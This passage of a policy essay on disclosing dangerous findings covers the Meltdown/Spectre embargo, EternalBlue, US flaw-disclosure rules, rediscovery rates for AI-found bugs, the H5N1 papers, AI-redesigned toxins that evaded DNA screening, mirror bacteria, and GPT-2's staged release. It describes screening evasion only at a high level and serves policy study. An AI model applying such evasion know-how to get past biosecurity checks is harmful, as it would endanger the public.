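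Outsiders can also use the list to check vendors. It showed 57 of the flaws reported in 2026 as closed, with a median fix time of 42 days. For 46 of the 57, Project Zero couldn't say when the first user's device had received protection. Six more flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre strained coordinated disclosure far more, because the flaws were in the processors of almost every modern computer. To save time, a processor predicts what work it will need to do next and does it in advance. The flaws could let one program exploit this process to read another program's passwords and other secrets. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where unrelated customers share machines.

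Jann Horn of Project Zero found Meltdown and Spectre in the spring of 2017, and his team reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June (Horn, 2018). Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired in late August. But a fix required coordinated changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, and Intel (2018) told Congress that Google had extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies involved. Google has made such an exception in ten of about 2,100 cases.

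During the embargo, a core group of companies developed fixes. Intel then told selected computer makers and cloud providers enough to test and install them, on condition that they stayed silent until 9 January.

The repairs helped to give the secret away. Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, is open source, so its developers discuss proposed changes in public. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria had already written a patch, called KAISER, for a lesser weakness. In the autumn, the Taipei Times (2018) reported, the team noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard to get it into Linux, sometimes without explaining why. Amazon wanted every Linux user to have one patch even though it had found that the patch made certain operations take about 400 per cent longer. The Graz researchers guessed that the patch must protect against something much worse,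 and on 3 December they ran their own tests and confirmed Meltdown.

By then Cyberus Technology, a German firm, had also found Meltdown. Willison (2018) identifies the public Linux patches as the biggest clues, and quotes an observer who thought one of them looked like a security fix prepared under deadline pressure. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day, six days earlier than planned.

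Intel told the Graz team that they were the fourth to report this kind of attack within months, according to Andy Greenberg's article in Wired, quoted in Gruber (2018). Paul Kocher, another of the discoverers, called the overlap "a crazy coincidence". cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) offers a better explanation. Researchers in this area read the same papers and start from the same known results, so the next unexplored step looks much the same to all of them.

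Intel's choice of whom to tell caused a political row. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reported that the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba had advance notice. At a Senate hearing covered in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), Senator John Thune said Huawei had also been told. A former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) thought it nearly certain that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws by monitoring the companies' communications, although researchers had no evidence that anyone misused the information.

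The Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news, and a White House official said the NSA hadn't known about them either. CERT/CC, which coordinates such cases, also found out on 3 January. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January but that the leak came first. Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government in advance. ARM then said it had done so too, but neither company's warning reached the people responsible for advising the public.

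In its letter to Congress, Intel defended its decision to inform only a small group. It argued that telling the operators of hospitals or power stations would not have produced a fix any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. Intel may be right about writing the fix, but its argument leaves out installing it, and operators could have used the time to plan tests and shutdowns. The official advice also suffered, since the Homeland Security response team first pointed users to an advisory that listed replacing the chip as the only complete fix.

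Smaller cloud companies were also at a disadvantage. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could reassure their customers almost at once, while Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, a smaller competitor, complained that others had had a six-month head start. Several early patches caused new problems. One Microsoft update stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting, and another mistakenly gave any user of certain Windows systems complete control of the machine. In a letter published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and Representative Greg Walden argued that notifying companies late can itself increase the danger when those companies must test patches thoroughly.

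Manion considered the process "reasonably successful", since competitors cooperated and the largest providers protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had tried too hard to prevent a leak. CERT/CC tells more people in such cases and accepts the extra risk. He knew of only a few leaks from organisations that CERT/CC had told privately in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He also thought that embargoes should be shorter when more parties are involved, and that an embargo of this size was unlikely to last for months.

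Briefing governments just before the planned publication date wouldn't have solved the problem. Microsoft has a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice, but as Manion pointed out, Meltdown and Spectre became public six days early.

It is harder to judge whether the embargo prevented attacks. Intel said it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws, but a witness at the Senate hearing pointed out that nobody had a way to tell whether anyone had.

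### EternalBlue

The companies behind the Meltdown embargo intended to fix the flaws, whereas the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use it. The agency broke into computers through this flaw with a tool called EternalBlue. Nakashima and Timberg (2017), in the Washington Post, reported that the NSA used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Former officials told them that it was extraordinarily productive for gathering intelligence, and that some at the agency had worried about what would happen if others got hold of it.

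In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish and sell hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. In January 2017 they advertised a set of Windows tools. According to Nakashima and Timberg, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. Microsoft rated the flaws critical in its bulletin but did not mention that thieves had a working attack. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

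On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It scrambled files, and the attackers demanded payment to restore them. Europol estimated that it hit over 200,000 victims in 150 countries before a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to halt it. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, an attack called NotPetya used the same tool and did damage that the White House put at 10 billion dollars. Both governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

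The damage in Britain shows that a patch does little if people don't install it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Some trusts also used old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. Microsoft released an emergency fix for those versions only after the attack had begun.

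One can therefore blame the hospitals, the thieves or the attackers as well as the NSA. But if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had years instead of two months to install the patch, and many vulnerable computers would have been retired in the meantime. That benefit has to be weighed against whatever the United States learned by using the tool, and outsiders can't judge how much that was worth.

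The NSA may also have lost exclusive control of these methods well before the leak. In *Buckeye*, Symantec (2019) reported that a hacking group usually linked to China had used related NSA tools from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec couldn't tell how the group got the tools, but suggested that the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. Each use of an attack method makes it harder to keep secret, because the target may observe it.

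### How the US government decides whether to tell a vendor

The United States has a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process dates from 2010, and the Obama administration revived it in 2014. The White House published the charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. The review board has representatives from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The government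 aims to inform the vendor within seven working days of a decision to disclose. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and against the harm to companies and to relations with allies if outsiders learn that the government knew about the flaw.

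These are sensible questions, but outsiders can seldom see the answers. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure does not show how long the agency used flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the rest were. EternalBlue would count as a success by this measure, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about the flaw it exploited.

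Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows exceptions for those covered by agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers. In 2016, before the charter was published, the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The bureau then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

### The chance that someone else finds it

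The government's case for keeping a flaw secret and a vendor's case for a long embargo both depend on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, gives the best-known estimate. It uses a private research group's data on more than 200 flaws for which the group had built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. The flaws remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them.

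If *p* is the annual chance of rediscovery, and the chance is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(90/365). An annual chance of 5.7 per cent gives about 1.4 per cent over the embargo, and 20 per cent gives about 5.4 per cent.

*Taking Stock* (2017) provides evidence for the higher rate. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and Android, and looked for cases in which several people had reported the same one. They estimated that people rediscover 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year.

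The two figures differ partly because the studies captured discoveries by different people. RAND counted a rediscovery only when it became public, which left out attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so its figure probably understates how often someone else knows of a flaw. The flaws it studied also came from a single group that chose them for use in attacks, perhaps partly because they were hard to find. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports from researchers who often search the same popular products, so their figure may be too high for obscure software.

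The assumption of a steady daily rate is also doubtful. RAND's own figure for 90 days was under 1 per cent, lower than the formula gives. Herr and his colleagues found that around 20 per cent of Android flaws were rediscovered within 90 days, nearly four times the 5.4 per cent above. Flaws seem more likely to be found again soon after the first discovery when many people are following the same lead, as they were with Meltdown. The formula gives a risk of rediscovery of about 12 per cent over Meltdown's 216 days of secrecy, even at the higher rate, yet at least two other teams found it.

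The longer an intelligence agency keeps a flaw secret, the greater the chance that someone else finds it. Even at the low estimate of 5.7 per cent a year, that chance reaches about 25 per cent over five years. At 20 per cent a year, it reaches about 67 per cent. Neither figure includes the risk of theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

In 2026 many people who fix software began to doubt that these estimates still apply. If one researcher finds a flaw with a widely available AI model, another can find it the same way the next day. In April members of oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, discussed the problem in a thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, already limited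 embargoes to 90 days. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

Stanley also had a practical reason. The number of reports had grown so much that his projects' procedures for handling them were "bursting at the seams". Private work is slower because fewer people can help, and the delay is easier to justify for one serious flaw than for hundreds that may not stay secret anyway.

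Tarreau (2026) quotes a reply on the list that agreed with Stanley, and in May Coopersmith (2026) observed that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to be reaching the same view. This is the opinion of some overworked volunteers and professionals, and nobody on the list had measured a new rediscovery rate. But they see the duplicate reports arrive, so they would be among the first to notice a change.

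Stanley also worried that an AI company might learn of a secret flaw from a researcher who had used its model, and then reveal it to other customers. He suggested that people working under an embargo shouldn't use AI to write the patch. Dahlman (2026) thought this danger was smaller, at least for flaws reported to these lists, which limit embargoes to 14 days. Training a new model takes much longer than that, so the flaw would be public before any model had learned it.

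Suppose AI tools raised the chance of someone else finding a flaw within 90 days to 50 per cent. Keeping the chance of rediscovery below 5 per cent would then limit an embargo to roughly a week. A company holding 1,000 unfixed flaws for 90 days would expect others to find about 14 of them even at RAND's rate, and 500 at this hypothetical one.

However, shorter embargoes don't give maintainers more time to write fixes. One contributor to the thread asked people who publish AI-found flaws to have their AI write a possible patch too. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) proposes a larger effort, coordinated nationally and internationally among governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. He also highlights old systems that no vendor supports, which would still have no patch after an embargo of any length. Anthropic's Project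 Glasswing instead gave selected organisations early access to an unreleased model to find and fix flaws.

Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline so far. It has long treated a public patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure, because skilled attackers can study the patch and find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that this now takes less skill and about 1,000 dollars. Project Zero still gives users 30 days to install a patch before it publishes the details, but the hospitals that WannaCry hit had not installed theirs 59 days after its release.

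## Dangerous biology: the H5N1 flu papers and AI-redesigned toxins

A software company can write a patch and send it to every customer within weeks, but biologists who discover a danger seldom have so quick a fix. Manufacturers need months to make a vaccine against a new strain of flu, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. Publishing a dangerous result in biology can therefore leave people exposed for longer than publishing a software flaw, which strengthens the case for withholding some details. But when US advisers tried to withhold parts of two papers on bird flu in 2011, they found that the government had no workable way to do it.

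### The flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. It doesn't spread easily from person to person, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found evidence that it could. They made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu might spread in people.

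Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the research, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, to review both papers. In December the board recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that selected scientists would have received the full versions.

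On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments could discuss them. The pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization convened a group, mostly flu researchers and health officials, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. Its members questioned the authors, consulted flu and security experts and heard a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had clarified some points.

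The US health secretary accepted this advice in April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his final version to an American journal, and granted it later that month. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June. The researchers ended their pause on 23 January 2013.

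### What the board disagreed about

The board's general rule was to support publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or unless the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority and minority both accepted this rule but disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper fell under either exception.

The majority and minority disagreed partly about how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded from Fouchier's paper that his modified viruses did spread this way and appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain. The minority worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

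They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority argued that health officials who knew which mutations mattered could look for them in viruses taken from birds, pigs and people. Officials could then judge which strains were most threatening, choose strains for vaccines, and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so watching for Fouchier's mutations could distract from more important ones. They also argued that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

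The minority's second point is more damaging because it applies even if Fouchier had found exactly the right mutations. As Shevlane and Dafoe argue, knowledge helps defenders only if they have a practical remedy. Governments could build better surveillance, but in 2012 they hadn't yet done so.

The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Flu researchers depend on countries with outbreaks to send them samples, and Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. The board feared that the United States would damage this cooperation if it withheld findings that might protect people in such countries.

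Other critics were more concerned about accidents than deliberate misuse. The board was satisfied that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, but it expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. A detailed paper makes those experiments easier, and every laboratory that repeats them is another place a virus could escape from.

The argument remains unsettled. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used findings of this kind in a list of H5N1 mutations for surveillance laboratories to watch for, roughly as the majority had hoped, but the papers have not clearly led to early warning of a pandemic. Nobody has publicly linked either paper to an attack or an outbreak, but a decade or so without an attack is weak evidence about a risk that was always small in any one year.

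### Why redaction failed

The December recommendation depended on giving the full details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The United States had no lawful way to do this. Under a 1985 policy, the government either classifies the basic research it funds or leaves it unrestricted. Classifying the details would have kept them from most of the foreign health officials who were supposed to use them. If officials distributed unclassified details themselves, freedom of information law might have required them to release the details to anyone who asked. Sending unpublished details abroad could also have broken export rules that do not apply to published research.

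Even if the details had been shared only through a lawful channel, they might not have stayed secret for long. The World Health Organization's network had about 140 national flu centres at the time. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 76 per cent. The details were also unusually easy to pass on, since someone could recite a short list of mutations over the telephone.

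Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers of the March meeting had arranged it to find a way out of a difficult situation. The majority gave other reasons for changing its advice, including the authors' clarifications. But selective sharing had been ruled out, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and leaving out details that health officials might need. This probably moved some votes towards publication.

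The board's majority and minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share such findings with people who had a legitimate need to know, and that officials should identify dangerous research early. By the time the board saw the papers, Fouchier had already told a conference that his experiment had worked, so anyone hoping to imitate it knew it was possible.

### US policy since 2012

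The government acted on the second point first. On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, it issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and H5N1, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required the health department to review such projects before funding them.

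In May 2024 the Biden administration combined and widened these rules in a policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding in China and other countries of concern for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. It suspended such funding elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They had 120 days to do so and missed the deadline in September 2025.

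The order also told officials to revise a 2024 framework that would have required anyone spending federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. A 2026 paper, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, still describes this requirement as something the policy "would have established".

These policies mostly control which experiments the government pays for. None of them set up the channel the board had wanted for sharing sensitive results. Researchers built one 13 years later for a paper in Science, with funding from a company.

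### Toxins that screening missed

Biologists who want to make a protein usually start by ordering the DNA that encodes it. Companies that sell DNA screen these orders by comparing them with known toxins and pathogens. This works well for natural sequences, but AI protein-design tools can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and possibly its effect, stays the same. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

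In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used publicly available AI tools to design thousands of versions of ricin, a well-known poison. They asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would catch the designs. The screening caught almost none of them. A White House biosecurity official who read the resulting paper told Horvitz that he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

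Horvitz and Wittmann then organised a larger study with makers of screening software and other biosecurity experts. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published it in Science as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They started with 72 natural proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. From these they generated 76,080 altered sequences, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), and sent them to four developers of screening software. They also used software to predict each altered protein's shape and estimate which versions were most likely to work. The researchers repeated the test after the developers had updated their tools.

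Before the updates, the results varied widely between tools. One flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After most of the developers had updated their tools, the average was 72 per cent. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann and colleagues, gives an average of 97 per cent after the updates because it counts only the variants whose predicted shapes made them most likely to work. If those predictions are good, the higher figure is the better measure of safety, since many of the other variants would probably do nothing.

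Nobody knows how good the predictions are, because the team didn't make any of the proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that international treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. The study therefore shows that the screening had a gap and that the updates narrowed it, but not that someone could have made a working poison.

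### Telling the firms first

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed their procedure for software flaws. The screening developers and a few government officials heard about the problem first. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, heard next, in about July 2024. The team told the members about the weakness and, at the same time, where to get the updated software. The preprint appeared in December 2024, and the Science paper on 2 October 2025.

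The consortium's members waited about nine months, much longer than software researchers usually allow and three times as long as Google's Project Zero gives a vendor. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had fixes within a week or two. The team then spent months checking whether those fixes worked for toxins other than ricin, which seems a good reason to delay. But Wittmann says deciding what to publish took another year and a half or more.

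A long delay was probably less dangerous here than it would be in software, because few people seem to be trying to order toxins. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the study, says his company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. But that count leaves out anyone whose order looked innocent, as an order for the redesigned sequences could. It is also poor evidence about companies with weaker screening than Twist's.

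There is evidence that such companies exist. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a test from May 2024 in which Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed disguised orders related to the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill them. The industry consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company might well have refused the same order from a stranger. Still, better software for recognising sequences doesn't help much if a trusted name is enough to get an order approved.

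### Who gets to see the data

Science rejected the toxin study when it was first submitted because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. The journal's reviewers needed details to judge the work, but the team believed that some of those details could help an attacker. The H5N1 papers submitted in 2011, by contrast, were so detailed that the board wanted parts removed.

The experts they consulted disagreed. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, recalls in the same podcast that some thought such information should never be shared because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. The team eventually asked how much each item would help someone who could already download the same AI tools. This marginal risk test let them publish much more in 2025 than they had in the preprint.

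They restricted three kinds of material, in ascending order of concern. The first was the altered sequences, which would save an attacker some work. The second was those sequences with the results showing which ones the screening had missed. The third was the code for the whole process. Anyone can read the paper, which describes the weakness and gives the detection rates after the fix.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation where Alexanian works, decides who gets the restricted material. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian says most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get access. Anyone IBBIS turns down receives the reasons and can challenge them. Successful applicants sign an agreement that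 includes a confidentiality requirement.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and to pass the job to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted such an arrangement.

Several differences from the H5N1 case made this easier. A company and a non-profit can sign a confidentiality agreement and don't have to answer freedom of information requests. Far fewer people need 76,080 altered sequences than would need to know which flu mutations to look for, and nobody can pass on a large dataset by phone. The team could also offer a fix. If the screening firms had been unable to improve their software, the paper would have shown readers how to exploit a weakness that nobody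 could repair.

Sometimes researchers can avoid the problem by withholding the details. Michigan Public describes an earlier team that asked an AI tool for molecules resembling nerve agents and got 40,000 in under six hours. The team announced the result as a warning but did not publish the structures. Defenders didn't need them to understand the warning, so the team didn't have to share anything selectively.

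Tiered access has weaknesses. A committee can check who someone is more easily than it can predict what they will do later, and nobody can retrieve a leaked file, even if the recipient signed a confidentiality agreement. The system also gives one small organisation control over research that other scientists may need, and that organisation receives money from the company whose researchers led the study. Publishing the reasons for refusing requests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

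Others are now proposing similar arrangements for AI systems in biology. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommend that developers restrict access to each tool according to its risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares their plan with a proposal in *Science* to restrict some of the biological data used to train such tools. Developers can restrict a tool only while they control it. The toxin study used models that anyone could already download, so the researchers could restrict access to their results but could not stop others from using the same models to produce similar ones.

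The screening may also fall behind again. Diggans would like to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. Alexanian expects future tools to design harmful proteins that resemble nothing in nature, which screening based on resemblance would miss. She wants AI developers to have a routine way, before publishing, to warn the people who can respond.

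### A warning about something that does not exist yet

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 spoke up at a much earlier stage of research. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic “mirror” bacteria* (Field, 2024) explains that a molecule's handedness affects how it interacts with others. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of these molecules. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms, and nobody has made one.

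On 12 December, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed versions of those in ordinary bacteria, unless new research convincingly shows that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The organisms that eat or infect ordinary bacteria might also leave mirror bacteria alone. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. Jack Szostak, a Nobel-winning chemist and one of the 38, said in The New York Times (2024) that the consequences "could be globally disastrous".

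They chose to speak early because the work could still be stopped. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria but were at least a decade from making one. Making one would take a great deal of money, so funders could prevent it by refusing to fund the work. But funders, and the scientists applying to them, would refuse only if they knew about the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the threat is avoidable only if there is "common knowledge of it". If one laboratory had quietly given up the work, that would not have stopped the others, because they would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

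An obvious objection is that the warning also draws attention to the danger, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible now knows that mirror bacteria might do it, and can consult a 299-page technical report on whether they are feasible. The scientists couldn't avoid this hazard by being vague, because they were asking colleagues to abandon a line of research and had to show that the danger was realistic. The same evidence could persuade someone else to take up that research.

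This objection is easy to overrate, though, because silence would not have kept the idea secret. Researchers were already working towards mirror cells for innocent reasons and would have published their progress. A malicious group would then have found the idea and many of the methods in scientific journals. The warning helps such a group much less than ten more years of open research would have.

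The objection becomes stronger if the technology gets cheap anyway. In Think Global Health, some of those who issued the warning admit that once mirror bacteria became feasible, it would be hard to stop someone motivated enough from building something terrible. That person could still read the published warning. The warning was worth giving if it leads people to avoid the work that would make mirror bacteria feasible, which depends on what governments and funders do over many years.

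Some of the early response was encouraging. Kate Adamala, one of the authors, stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists built the first bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome, supported a halt but noted that research in this area could help to develop drugs. The authors did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, began working with institutions around the world, and universities in Manchester and Singapore were among those that agreed to hold meetings on the findings. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium.

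None of this is legally binding. An article in Think Global Health says that self-restraint by scientists is not enough and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy. The flu researchers' pause was not legally binding either, and it ended when the researchers who had declared it decided to resume work.

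## GPT-2: withholding a model that others could rebuild

The argument over publishing dangerous results spread to AI research in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and described what it could do but withheld the full version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. A good result usually took a few tries, and about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

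The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. It admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some other groups could rebuild the model.

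### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The larger versions had more weights, or parameters, and generally wrote more coherent text.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | About 250,000 samples of text from each version, for building detectors |
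| 20 August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI's own detector |

Meanwhile, four universities studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had hand-picked some of the better stories, as a propagandist might. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) explains in its methods appendix that 125 people read each text in the first stage of the Cornell team's first experiment, and that the only real article was a story about North Korea. In a later test without hand-picking, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10.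 *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI treated the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. If a developer always compares a model with its own previous release, small increases can add up to a large one.

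Detecting GPT-2's text turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95 per cent of the time on the full model's writing, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 per cent or more. Suppose a machine wrote 10,000 of the million posts on a website, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on human and machine posts alike. It would flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag 9,990 machine posts and 990 human ones.

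A campaign of machine-written propaganda may be easier to detect than a single post. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of this text but rarely mistook human writing for machine writing. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 per cent of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators have good reason to suspect that the network is using a language model.

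OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Its staff saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found nobody writing the code to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so the warning had apparently created some of the interest that OpenAI was worried about. In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But this kind of monitoring would miss a government or a capable criminal group, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

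### The students who rebuilt it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full-sized model. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimated that he had spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Training took about a week on computers that Google lent him through a research programme without asking for formal qualifications.

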